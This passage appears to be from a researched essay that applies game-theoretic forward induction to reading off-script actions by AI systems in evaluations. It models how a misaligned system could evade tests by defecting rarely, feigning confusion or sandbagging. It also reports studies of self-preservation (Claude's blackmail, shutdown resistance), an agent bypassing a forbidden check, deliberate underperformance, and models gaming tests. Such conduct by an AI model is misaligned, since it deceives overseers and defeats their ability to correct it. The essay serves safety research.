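But participants also played a shortened Game 1 that began with their own first choice. In this version the computer had given nothing up, so under both rules participants should stop at once. People who used forward induction would have continued more often in the full game than in the shortened one. Only six participants did, four of them by a small margin, while 24 continued more often in the shortened game.

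Ghosh and her co-authors think attitudes to risk could explain the choices equally well. At its second choice in Game 1, the computer can take a sure 2 or gamble on getting 4. In Game 2 the sure payoff is 3, so the gamble is less tempting. A participant who thought only about that next decision would expect the computer to gamble in Game 1 and stop in Game 2, and would therefore choose as forward induction recommends. Several participants described reasoning this way. One whose choices fit forward induction wrote that on noticing the computer's odd assumptions, "I took a risk and I won a lot more". Ghosh and her co-authors conclude that the experiment doesn't firmly establish forward induction.

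Ghosh, Heifetz and colleagues then redesigned the games to separate the two explanations. In *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017), Games 1 and 2 were identical except for the payoff that the computer gave up at the start, so any difference in participants' choices would have to come from that payoff. The 50 participants were more likely to stop in Game 2 than in Game 1 (p < 0.01). However, the effect came from a minority, as 14 people stopped somewhat more often in Game 2, five stopped less often, and 31 behaved much the same in both games.

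Most participants saw nothing that needed explaining when the computer turned down its safe payoff. They thought it was taking a chance on a bigger one, as they would have done themselves. The researchers classed 40 of the 50 as risk-takers based on their written answers, and 39 as people who expected the computer to take risks. In Game 1, the computer's gamble depended on the participant making a poor last choice, which happened in only 2 of the 181 games that got that far.

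### Giving up a safe payoff in order to play

Most laboratory tests of forward induction use games like the one between Bob and Ann, in which one player can take a safe payoff or enter a second stage where each player prefers a different outcome. In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) found that offering the safe payoff changed how people played, but found only limited support for forward induction. Part of the effect came from offering it to just one player, which made him stand out and made his preferred outcome an obvious one to settle on, whatever payoff he had given up.

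In *An Experimental Test of the Robustness and the Power of Forward Induction*, Shahriar (2014) examined this problem with other kinds of asymmetry, including some that the players created themselves in a game that began fully symmetric. The forward-induction prediction held up, and Shahriar describes it as robust. In *Forward induction*, Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016) asked players to report their thinking in detail. Many showed an excellent understanding of the argument, and their reports were more closely associated with forward-induction play than reports that appealed to the advantage of moving first. So some people reason this way, and in some games their reasoning affects what they do.

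Other experiments found the same behaviour where forward induction could not have caused it. In *Loss-avoidance and forward induction in experimental coordination games* (Cachon and Camerer, 1996), groups at first settled on outcomes that were poor for everyone. A fee for playing then turned those outcomes into losses, and the groups moved to better ones. When the fee was optional, forward induction could explain the improvement, since nobody would choose to pay and then accept a loss. But play also improved when everyone had to pay, and players can't infer anyone's plans from a compulsory fee. Cachon and Camerer therefore propose a simpler principle, that people expect others to avoid strategies that always lose money.

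Huck and Müller (2005) tested a similar rival explanation in a game where the first player could publicly "burn" some of her payoff before the main stage. First movers did well, but they did about as well in a version where they chose between two identical games and gave up nothing, so moving first seems to have been enough to give them the advantage.

### When people bring their own payoffs

The clearest failure of forward induction comes from *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction* (Balkenborg and Nagel, 2015), in which 154 students played a game 3,700 times in Bonn in 1989 and 1990. In about half of the plays, player 1 could either take 7 points, leaving player 2 with 4, or enter a bargaining stage. In the rest, the players went straight to the bargaining stage. In that stage, each player proposed either an equal split of 6 points each or an unequal split of 9 for player 1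 and 3 for player 2. If their proposals differed, both got nothing.

If player 1 enters and proposes the equal split, he can earn at most 6, less than the 7 he gave up. Under forward induction, player 2 should therefore infer that player 1 entered to get the 9 points, and accept 3 rather than get nothing. Player 1 should foresee this and enter.

| | After player 1 gave up 7 points | No safe payoff on offer |
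|---|---|---|
| Player 1 proposed the unequal split | 57% | 11% |
| Player 2 proposed the unequal split | 18% | 4% |
| They agreed on the equal split | 38% | 86% |
| They agreed on the unequal split | 13% | 1% |
| They failed to agree | 49% | 14% |

Player 1 took the safe 7 points in 88% of the plays that offered them, and fewer than 2% ended in the forward-induction outcome. Entry did affect player 2s, who were more likely to propose the unequal split after it. But entering and asking for 9 points earns more than 7 on average only if player 2 agrees more than about 78% of the time. Player 2s agreed 18% of the time, so this choice earned about 1.6 points on average.

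Experience helped a little. Player 2s later agreed more often in sessions where more player 1s had entered and asked for 9 points (a rank correlation of 0.63), but never often enough to make entering worthwhile.

Balkenborg and Nagel suspect that the points were not the players' real payoffs. In other experiments, many people prefer getting nothing to accepting a quarter of the total. If more than two ninths of player 2s feel that way, a player 1 who cares only about points does better by taking the 7. Then only player 1s who like fairness enough to prefer 6 points each to a split of 7 and 4 have a reason to enter. Player 2 should therefore read the move in the opposite way, as a sign that player 1 will propose the equal split.

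Either reading would be correct if the players agreed about the payoffs, but they had no way to know whether they did. Entry also did little to predict player 1's next move, since 57% of those who entered proposed one split and 43% the other. The disagreement about payoffs arose even though everybody could see the same numbers on the screen, and it could be large, unlike the tiny one in Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's example.

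Fairness alone doesn't account for the results. Working out that only fair-minded players should enter takes four steps of reasoning. Balkenborg and Nagel think that is more than most people manage, which would explain why so few fair-minded players entered. A simpler possibility is that player 1s expected player 2 to choose at random. Entering would then be worth at most 4.5, so they took the 7 for staying out. But the same expectation would have kept people out of the more symmetric games in which forward induction has succeeded.

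People also find it hard to infer a type from a decision to stay. *Unveiling the Failure of Positive Selection* (Chang, Kim and Lim, 2024) studied bargaining between a seller and a buyer who privately knew how much he valued the good. The buyer could leave for another option, so a seller should expect those who stay to value the good more. Theory predicts that sellers profit substantially from this inference. In a two-round experiment, only a few participants reasoned as the theory requires.

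### Looking only a few moves ahead

Backward induction requires less of an observer than forward induction, because she doesn't have to explain earlier moves, but people often fail at it too, even when a lot of money is at stake. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022) uses more than 40 years of data from the American television show *The Price Is Right*. Contestants take turns to spin a wheel, and each must decide whether to spin again, which could improve the total or push it over the limit. Backward induction gives the best choice at every point, yet contestants systematically departed from it. Many seem to have considered only how to beat the next contestant and ignored anyone after that. Contestants' choices improved over the decades.

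People who can work backwards from the end of a game notice when others can't. *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* (Rampal, 2020) used a game in which two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever takes the last item loses. The second player can always win by making each pair of moves remove four items in total. Players could say whether they wanted to go first or second, and they received 500 units for winning after going first, 200 for winning after going second and 50 for losing. Going first is therefore worthwhile only if the opponent has at least a one-in-three chance of making a mistake.

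In the first of two experiments, with 154 participants, at most half of those in each session practised the game for 12 rounds. Over those rounds, the share of them who asked to go first fell from 78% to under 3%. Once they knew they were playing newcomers, many asked to go first again. In the first two of these rounds, going first earned more on average than going second (216 against 194). The experienced players were plainly trying to exploit mistakes, since those who went first took every chance to win that a newcomer's mistake gave them.

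The second experiment, with 102 participants, comes closer to an evaluator's problem. Experienced players saw how their opponent had just played a similar game against a computer that never made mistakes, instead of learning whether the opponent was a newcomer. They were more likely to ask for the first move if the opponent had lost.

Rampal's players took a mistake as evidence of weak reasoning and expected the opponent to reason poorly again. Neither backward nor forward induction describes this inference from past conduct. Under backward induction, a player has no reason to expect a second mistake after a first, and under forward induction, she looks for a reason behind the move. Rampal's players were often right, because the mistakes were real. Opponents had nothing to gain by faking them, since losing to the computer cost 450 units, more than they could gain by misleading the next player.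 An evaluator can't always rely on that, because an AI system in the three-move game could gain by faking weak reasoning.

### A surprising move as an experiment

Experimenters usually assume that a player makes a surprising move because of what will follow in the same game. Clark, Fudenberg and He (2022) argue in *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models* that a player who will meet many similar opponents may instead make a losing move to find out how they respond.

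In their example, player 1 can stay out or enter in one of two ways, In1 and In2. If he enters, player 2 chooses L or R without knowing which way he entered. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

| Player 2's choice | If player 1 stays out | If he plays In1 | If he plays In2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | 2, 1 |
| R | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | −5, −1 |

In1 always loses 1, so staying out is always better than In1. Under forward induction, if player 1 enters, player 2 should conclude that player 1 chose In2 and should choose L. Player 1 should foresee this, choose In2 and get 2.

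Now suppose that player 1 is new to the game and doesn't know how player 2s usually respond.

1. He can find out by entering. In1 and In2 are equally informative, because either way he sees whether player 2 chooses L or R.
2. If he thinks the chance of L is λ, In2 is worth 7λ − 5 to him in the current round, and In1 is worth −1. In1 is therefore the cheaper test whenever λ is below four sevenths. At λ = 0.3, for example, In2 would cost him 2.9 on average.
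3. The test can be worth its price. If he expects to play 100 more rounds, thinks there is a 10% chance that player 2s generally choose L, and could settle the question with one test, the information is worth about 20 to him and costs 1.
4. If most of the players who enter are testing in this way, player 2s are right to choose R. The newcomers see R, learn that entering doesn't pay, and stay out from then on.

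Clark, Fudenberg and He prove that this pattern can persist even when players are very patient and live long enough to learn a great deal. Forward induction rules it out on the grounds that no rational player would choose In1. That is correct in a single game, but a player who wants information can have a good reason to choose In1.

They also describe a second way forward induction can fail. In a three-player game, the second player never makes a certain bad move, even as a test, but the third player may start out believing that he does. She sees his move only when the first two players both experiment, which is rare. Most third players therefore never get enough evidence to correct this belief, and the way they play because of it keeps the others from entering. An evaluator who sees very few off-script actions could keep a wrong explanation of them for the same reason.

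The objection has limits. Clark and colleagues point out that in signalling games such as the beer-quiche game, models of learning lead to predictions similar to those of the intuitive criterion. Players also have no reason to experiment unless they can later use what they learn.

An AI system might have such a reason if it faced the same evaluator many times and could carry information from one run to the next. Suppose that following the script is worth 1.9 to the system, and that it thinks she is equally likely to stop every off-script run or none. As before, those odds are too poor to justify leaving the script in a single run. But if it leaves the script once and she does not stop it, it learns that she never will, and it can gain an extra 0.1 in every later run. With at least 19 more runs to come, that prospect justifies risking 1.9 once. An evaluator who treated each run as a separate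 game would try to explain the move by what the system could gain in that run, and would miss that it was testing how she responds.

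## What would have to be true for the inference to work in an AI evaluation?

The three-move game has one run and one surprising action, but an evaluator usually has a long series of runs, most of them uneventful. Kovařík and colleagues model such a series. In their model, a company has built an AI coding assistant and worries that it might write code with security holes, perhaps on purpose. The company runs 1,000 tests and, if it finds no holes, uses the assistant 10,000 times. Before testing, it thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned. Complying means writing secure code, and defecting means writing vulnerable code.

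### What a clean record proves

The naive case for safety assumes that a misaligned assistant defects at a fixed rate, say on 1% of inputs. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is then 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record makes misalignment very unlikely.

This argument fails if the assistant acts strategically. If it can recognise every test, it complies during testing and defects afterwards. If it can't tell tests from real work, it has to choose one rate of defection, p, for both. Suppose it gets 1 for each defection in use and nothing for anything else. Its expected payoff is its chance of passing times the number of defections that follow:

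(1 − p)^1000 × p × 10,000.

The best choice is p = 1/1001. The table assumes that an aligned assistant never makes a mistake.

| Misaligned assistant | Chance it passes all tests | Chance of misalignment after a clean record | Security holes if the company uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects on a fixed 1% of inputs | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Can't tell tests from real work | 37% | 27% | 10 |

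So realistic tests catch a misaligned assistant 63% of the time and give it a reason to defect only rarely. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) likewise finds that a developer who hides whether a task is real can both screen out a misaligned system and discipline it.

The last row of the table depends heavily on the assistant's exact payoffs. Suppose it also gets 0.001 for each task it completes honestly in use. Always complying is then worth 10, while defecting at the rate of 1/1001 is worth only about 7, so it does best by never defecting. If two analysts disagree by 0.001 about the value of each honest task, one could therefore expect ten security holes and the other none.

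An assistant may find clues about whether it is being tested in some inputs and not in others. If clues appear only in real work, the assistant can comply until it sees an unmistakable one, and extra tests will never catch it. If clues appear only in tests, an input without clues is its best opportunity to defect. Some tests will also lack clues, so it may defect on one of those and reveal itself.

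### What one off-script action proves

Suppose the evaluator sees an off-script action. Let d be the rate at which a misaligned system takes that action and e the rate at which an aligned system takes it by mistake. By Bayes' rule, seeing the action once multiplies the odds of misalignment by d/e. In the earlier example, with rates of 1% and 0.1%, this factor was ten.

The effect of a tenfold increase in the odds of misalignment depends on the starting probability. It raises a 50% chance to 91%, but a 1% chance only to 9%.

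Uneventful runs are also evidence. Suppose a misaligned system goes off-script at a fixed rate of 1% of runs (d), an aligned system does so in 0.1% (e), and the evaluator has seen one off-script action in 1,000 runs. A misaligned system would have produced about ten such actions. The one action, taken alone, favours misalignment by ten to one, but the full record favours the aligned explanation by about 840 to 1.

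But a strategic system needn't defect at a fixed rate. If a misaligned assistant defects on 1 in 1,001 inputs and an aligned one errs on 1 in 1,000, their records are almost identical, so neither a clean record nor a single defection distinguishes them.

The two rates can also be equal when nobody makes a mistake. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes a game in which a highly capable AI system can display its capability or give up some payoff to hide it. If people would shut down any system that looked highly capable, both aligned and misaligned systems prefer to hide, provided the loss and the risk of detection are low enough. An evaluation then catches both types equally often, so discovering that a system hid its capability reveals deliberate deception but gives no evidence about whether the system is misaligned.

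### Rates and reasons

An evaluator who uses forward induction looks for a motive, so she doesn't need the rates d and e. Suppose both are 1%, and the only motive she can find is a misaligned one. She will conclude that the system is misaligned, even though equal rates mean that the action is no evidence either way. When honest mistakes are common, she should rely on the rates instead.

Forward induction is useful when the evaluator has no rates for how often each type takes the action. If she believed that no type would ever take it, d/e is 0/0, and Bayes' rule gives no answer.

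The same gap appears in a recent model of the off-switch problem, the problem of ensuring that an AI system lets people switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reverses the roles of an AI evaluation. A human sends a message about her preferences, and a robot uses it to infer what she values. The robot then acts, does nothing, or defers to her, leaving her free to switch it off. If she sometimes chooses badly, the robot will defer only if it is uncertain about what she values.

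The equilibrium in this model requires the robot to hold some belief after every possible message. Bayes' rule determines that belief only for messages that some type of human would send. After any other message, the robot may believe anything. Forward induction would narrow those beliefs, but Benavoli and colleagues don't need it. They assume that each type sends its honest message, and in their main version random noise can reverse any of the human's choices, so every message has some probability. The robot can then treat even a strange message as ordinary preferences plus noise.

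They can justify assuming honesty because the robot's only aim is to serve the human, so she has no reason to deceive it. An evaluator can't assume honesty from a system that might be misaligned. She could still adopt their noise assumption, giving every type a small chance of taking any action by mistake, and Bayes' rule would then always give her an answer. But for a truly new action, that answer might depend on whether d is one in a million and e one in a billion or the other way round, and she would have no data on either.

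If she reads the action by forward induction instead, she relies on four conditions:

1. The system acts as if it had stable payoffs.
2. She and the system consider the same payoff states possible.
3. The system knows what she expects it to do.
4. Her state set includes the system's true type.

### Stable payoffs

The best evidence for stable payoffs comes from experiments in which models have to act on their choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 language models pairs of tasks and had them start the one they chose. They checked the choices for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. More capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. The models tended to choose shorter versions of tedious tasks, and all 20 avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear.

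Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. If so, a developer who knows exactly what the training rewarded could still be wrong about what the system values.

However, several of the 20 models strongly tended to pick an option because of its position in the list. Wang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but an evaluator who sees only one choice in one log can't. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports tests of 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term rewards. Changing the scenario around the choice moved some models' answers by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others.

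The method of asking also matters. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values 24 models stated in the abstract with their choices in concrete situations. When the models were allowed to decline to take sides in those situations, many did so consistently, and the correlation between stated values and choices fell to around zero or below.

The inference may be hardest to draw from long runs. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's errors into bias, the errors it repeats on every attempt, and variance, the errors that change between attempts. The longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. The models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are no longer the leading ones, but larger models weren't reliably more consistent. They were more consistent on easy questions and, in a noisier trend, less consistent on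 the hardest.

An evaluator can check whether an off-script action recurs by rerunning the task perhaps 30 times, roughly the number of samples Hägele and colleagues used per question. If the system takes the same action in 28 of the 30 runs, she has a consistent behavior to explain, but if it never happens again, she has little reason to look for a motive.

### Odd goals or poor reasoning

Even perfectly consistent behaviour doesn't reveal what a system wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. It proves that any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. More data won't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

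Suppose an agent fakes a passing test in every run. At least four explanations fit:

- it wants full credit and plans well;
- it wants to repair the program and wrongly believes that this is how to do it;
- it wants nothing, and its planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward;
- it wants to avoid faked passes, and its planner always picks the worst option for it.

Choosing the simplest explanation probably wouldn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure, explanations like the third are among the simplest. The first and the last are about equally simple, because reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner turns one into the other. The explanations that people find reasonable are probably more complex, since they have to describe in detail where the agent reasons well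 and where it doesn't.

Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about machines that infer what humans want, but their proof that any reward function can fit observed behaviour applies to any agent. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the agent's reward or planner, which observation can't supply. Forward induction includes one such assumption, that the agent reasons well whenever the observer can find a way to believe it. This assumption lets an evaluator infer a motive from an action, but the action itself can't confirm the assumption.

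The opposite assumption can mislead her too. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a person who has to choose between two options she can't compare. She may choose at random and reverse her choice the next time, so a robot that assumes she always has a preference will infer that she reasons badly. An evaluator could likewise mistake a system with no settled ranking of two outcomes for a confused one.

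### A shared state set

The evaluator can look for a motive using only her own state set. But to predict how the system will respond to her reasoning, she needs the system to share that set. She needs this, for example, to conclude that the system will stay on script because it expects her to stop it.

No experiment has established that an AI system and its evaluator share a state set, but models of AI oversight usually assume something similar. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) lets a designer and an AI system disagree about how likely each state of the world is, but "they agree on what can happen". The designer doesn't know the system's preferences, but has a complete list of possible ones with a probability for each. In the off-switch model, the robot's initial beliefs about the human are common knowledge, which Benavoli and colleagues concede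 is unlikely in real applications.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin proved that even a tiny difference between the evaluator's set of payoff states and the system's can matter. The evaluator can compare her set with the developer's, but she can't check the system's the same way. If she asks the system, its answer is another action she has to interpret.

### Knowing what the evaluator expects

An off-script action reveals a motive only if the system knew it was giving something up. Suppose the agent with the failing program believes that its task includes the deeper repair. It doesn't expect full credit for a routine patch, so it hasn't turned that credit down by doing more. The evaluator's inference from what it gave up would be wrong, even if she had every other payoff right.

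Kovařík and colleagues distinguish a system's general knowledge of its training, testing and use from a running copy's ability to tell which of these it is in. In mid-2025 they described models' scores on tests of such knowledge as respectable but not especially impressive, and expected the scores to rise.

They also reproduce a transcript in which a system's guess about its evaluator changed what it did. Claude 3.7 had read that a high score on a biology test would prevent its deployment, and planned to give some wrong answers. It then decided that the test's real purpose was probably to see whether it would do that, and answered correctly. An evaluator who saw only the correct answers would not have known that it had changed its plan.

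When a system knows more about the evaluator's expectations, its departures from them reveal more, but it can also better exploit her mistakes. In the game with figures of 2.1 and 1.9, for example, her error did harm only because the system knew about it.

### The true type in the evaluator's set

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) studies an agent that lists possible types for the other players, where a type is a complete rule of behaviour, and updates its beliefs as it watches them. If the true type is on the list, stays fixed, and is given a positive probability by the agent at the start, the agent's predictions eventually become accurate.

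Accurate predictions don't always identify the type. In one example, the other player cooperates when the agent does. Each time the agent fails to cooperate, the other player may stop cooperating for good, with a 10% chance for one type and a 50% chance for the other. Once he has stopped, both types behave identically, so the agent can predict him perfectly without ever being certain of his type.

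An agent that assumes a player's type is fixed can end up ruling out every type if the player switches between them. Suppose one type always chooses A, the other always chooses B, and chance decides each round which one is playing. After seeing both A and B, the agent has ruled out both types and has no belief left. An evaluator who assumes an AI system has one fixed character could run into the same problem if the system behaves very differently in different contexts.

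The results are worse if the true type isn't on the list. In another example, the agent has to match the other player's choices, which alternate left, right, left, right. The agent's only hypothesis is that they alternate right, left, right, left. It chooses wrongly every time but always expects the next attempt to succeed.

Albrecht and colleagues warn that beliefs over a list of types show only how likely each type is relative to the others on the list, and are "no measure of truth". Suppose an evaluator considers only two types, an aligned one that goes off script in 0.1% of runs and a misaligned one that does so in 1%, but a faulty tool causes the system to go off script in 5%. After 50 off-script actions in 1,000 runs, she will be practically certain that the system is misaligned, even though the misaligned type on her list would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing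 at least that many.

Their remedy is to test each type separately against the record. The agent simulates what that type would have done and rejects it if the observed actions look too different. In this example, the test would reject both types, so the evaluator would learn that her list is wrong but not what to add.

### Two readers of one log

The developer and the evaluator may meet these conditions to different degrees, or disagree slightly about the payoffs. Suppose they both read a log that ends just after the system goes off script in the three-move game. The table shows two small disagreements and what each reader concludes by forward induction. Each reader assumes that only their own figures are possible.

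| Disagreement and reader | Following the script | Faked pass | Deeper repair | Reading of the action | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the script: evaluator | 2.1 | 2 | 1 | No motive | Either |
| Value of the script: developer | 1.9 | 2 | 1 | It counted on continuing and will fake the pass | Stop the run |
| Value of the endings: evaluator | 2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | It will fake the pass | Stop the run |
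| Value of the endings: developer | 2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | It will make the repair | Let it continue |

If the developer and the evaluator disagree about the script's payoff, the developer sees a plan and the evaluator sees a malfunction. If they disagree about the payoffs of the endings, both see a plan, but one expects harm and the other expects help. To settle either disagreement, they need to compare their payoff figures rather than reread the log, since neither has misread it or made an error of logic.

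Backward induction would settle only the disagreement about the script, because both readers think the system prefers the faked pass to the repair, so both would stop the run. It can't settle the disagreement about the endings, because the readers expect different choices at the last move.

The readers would also move closer to agreement if each assigned some probability to the other's figure. Suppose the evaluator thinks the script is worth 1.9 to the system with 30% probability and 2.1 with 70%, and the developer reverses those probabilities. Both expect a system with the lower figure to go off script in 1% of runs, and one with the higher figure to do so by mistake in 0.1%. After one off-script action, the evaluator's probability for 1.9 rises from 30% to 81% and the developer's from 70% to 96%. Both now update in the same direction on the same log, and their disagreement shrinks from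 40 percentage points to 15.

### Why a system may gain by seeming confused

If evaluators respond more gently to mistakes than to deliberate harm, a misaligned system has a reason to make its actions look like mistakes. Kovařík and colleagues raise this possibility. They also model a system with a harmful option that the evaluator can't distinguish from compliance. In that model, a misaligned system never actually complies, because the harmful option is worth more to it and carries no extra risk.

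A misaligned system that can't disguise itself perfectly could still choose harmful actions that aligned systems often take by accident. Suppose every system takes some harmful action by accident in 1% of runs, and a misaligned system takes it deliberately in another 0.1%. The misaligned system's total rate is 1.1%, so each such action multiplies the odds of misalignment by only 1.1. After also counting the runs without the action, which slightly lower the odds, the evaluator would need about 47,000 runs, on average, for the odds to rise tenfold. Over 10,000 runs, the system could do deliberate harm about ten times with little risk that the evaluator would detect it from the action's frequency.

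Pretending to be confused helps the system only if the evaluator lets apparently confused systems continue, either because she expects a second senseless move or for some other reason. In the original three-move game it doesn't help, because she stops the run even if she thinks the action was a slip.

Bergemann and colleagues find the same dependence when a system pretends to be less capable than it is. In their model, a designer tests a system's capability and then limits its actions, for example by capping its spending. A system can fail a test on purpose but can't pass one that is beyond its capability. In one of their examples, more capable systems are also more biased. If the designer set the ideal limit for each system, one with a capability of 1 would get a limit of 0.7 and one with a capability of 0.8 would get 0.78, so the stronger system would pose as the weaker one. The designer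 can't prevent this while keeping those limits, and she can do no better than setting one limit for everyone without testing. If more capable systems are instead less biased, they already get the looser limits and have no reason to pretend, so testing works as well as if she knew everything about them.

An evaluator could remove the incentive by responding to apparent mistakes the same way she responds to deliberate harm. But if a perfectly aligned system made honest mistakes in 1% of runs, she would then interrupt it about 100 times in 10,000 runs.

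## When AI systems went off script, what turned out to be the cause?

An evaluator who wants to treat honest mistakes more gently than deliberate harm needs a way to tell them apart. Researchers call this model forensics or model incrimination, and its central question is whether the system knew it was violating the user's intent.

The evaluator in the three-move game sees one surprising move and has to respond. Forensic investigators can return the same system to the same point many times, change one detail, and see whether it still makes the move.

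### Reading the reasoning, then testing it

*Model Incrimination* sets out a two-step protocol. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and list motives that might explain the action. Then they alter the task or its surroundings in ways that should change the behaviour if a given motive is the real one. The first step supplies only hypotheses, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives it. Investigators also have no record of the true motive to check against, so their standard of proof is agreement between independent experiments.

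They practised on six environments in which models acting as agents do worrying things. In one, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has to add an automatic error check to a software library and then save a small file to the project's records. The check finds many old errors and blocks the save. Kimi can fix the errors first or bypass the check, which its instructions forbid. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

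Kimi's reasoning included remarks about how much work the fixes would be, so the investigators suspected that it was avoiding effort. If so, it should take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as they reduced the number of errors. If Kimi had instead misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have said so when the investigators described the situation as somebody else's, but it never did.

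The shortcut was therefore deliberate, and a hasty evaluator would overlook the payoff state in which the system prefers to avoid effort. Someone who considered only helpful and destructive systems would have had to attribute the shortcut to either confusion or malice.

A deliberate shortcut is misalignment only if Kimi knew that the user would object. A model that knew this might try to hide what it had done, so the investigators let Kimi choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the shortcut, and a broad one, which would catch it. Kimi was no more likely to choose the narrow review after cheating than after honest work.

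The investigators call this an absence-of-evidence case and warn that they could easily be wrong. Kimi might have suspected a test, misunderstood the question about the review, or been willing to cheat but not to cover it up. Suppose half the systems that knowingly cheat would hide it, and systems that cheat unknowingly never would. Finding no concealment would then only halve the odds that the system knew it was cheating.

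The same investigators found a clearer mistake in a task where Kimi had to write instructions to make an older model better at maths. Kimi often copied the answers to the practice questions into the instructions. It stopped when the investigators made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, so poor judgement explains the copying better than a wish to cheat does.

*Model Incrimination* also finds that reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to measure) is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones. If this holds more widely, evaluators have better grounds to look for a reason behind a surprising move when the model is strong than when it is weak.

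### Motives that the first reading left out

A model that disables its own off switch appears to have survival as a goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews the most comprehensive study of this behaviour, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. A model fetched each problem with the same command, and partway through, it learned that the next use would shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted it as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

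They then told the models to allow the shutdown. GPT-5's resistance rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4's fell only to 72%. When the prompt made clear that Grok 4 should allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task, it resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate dropped to 2% only when the instruction took priority over all others.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind traced the resistance to confusion about which instruction took priority, finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. According to Thorstad, their team eliminated it in three leading models by explaining that, to shut down, the models only had to keep asking for the next problem. It also disappeared when the team told the models they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them, which should have made a model that wanted to survive resist more.

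The missing payoff state was therefore one in which the system values finishing its assigned task and places no special value on staying switched on. This is less worrying than a survival instinct, but a system that puts finishing a list of sums ahead of an order to stop is still hard to control. Grok 4's 67% is also hard to attribute to unclear wording, though Thorstad points out that most of the problem cases came from this one model and that the task involved no significant harm.

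The best-known case of apparent self-preservation is a blackmail attempt. Anthropic gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. Claude could work out from the emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

When Hopman and colleagues removed a prompt line instructing the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, Claude Opus 4.1's rate of blackmail fell from 86% to 18%. Separately, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had almost no effect on how often it blackmailed. The first reading of the blackmail had left out a system that values following its prompt's apparent instructions, which here seemed to include protecting its goals. This accounts for about four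 fifths of the blackmail. Some other motive has to explain the 18% rate that remained after the line was removed.

Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic has since attributed the behaviour to internet text in the training data that portrays AI as evil and bent on surviving, and that the company says newer models no longer behave this way. This is compatible with the explanation from Hopman and colleagues, who identify what triggered the blackmail in this scenario, which an evaluator needs to know to predict the next run. Anthropic's account concerns where the tendency came from, which matters to a developer who wants to retrain the model.

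In another case from *Model Incrimination*, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 did badly on purpose in a maths test after reading a document that described what would happen to its deployment if it scored too well. R1 often took the document as an instruction to underperform, though the natural suspicion is that it hid its ability because it wanted to be deployed. The investigators think training may encourage models to treat such a document as an instruction, because the documents a model finds in a training task usually matter to the task.

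In that reading, R1 has the payoffs of an ordinary obedient system, and the first reading was wrong about what R1 believed the user wanted. Forward induction would correctly have ruled out a slip, since R1 chose the wrong answers deliberately. But an evaluator who assumed that R1 understood the document as she did would still have inferred the wrong type.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated test scenarios either as puzzles to solve by unconventional means or as simulations without consequences, in which it should play along. Lindner and colleagues found that Gemini models sometimes recognised which misaligned action a scenario was testing for and then deliberately took it. To explain this, an evaluator would need two more payoff states, one in which the system values a clever solution and one in which it values giving the scenario the ending it seems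 to call for. Models of strategic testing are usually built on the assumption that a system behaves better when it spots a test, but these Gemini models sometimes behaved worse.

A single action can also have several motives. Researchers advised by Rajamanoharan and Nanda asked a later Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, to improve an email to investors. Kimi found a legal review among the company's papers showing that the main client used the product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. It added warnings to the email in 65% of runs.

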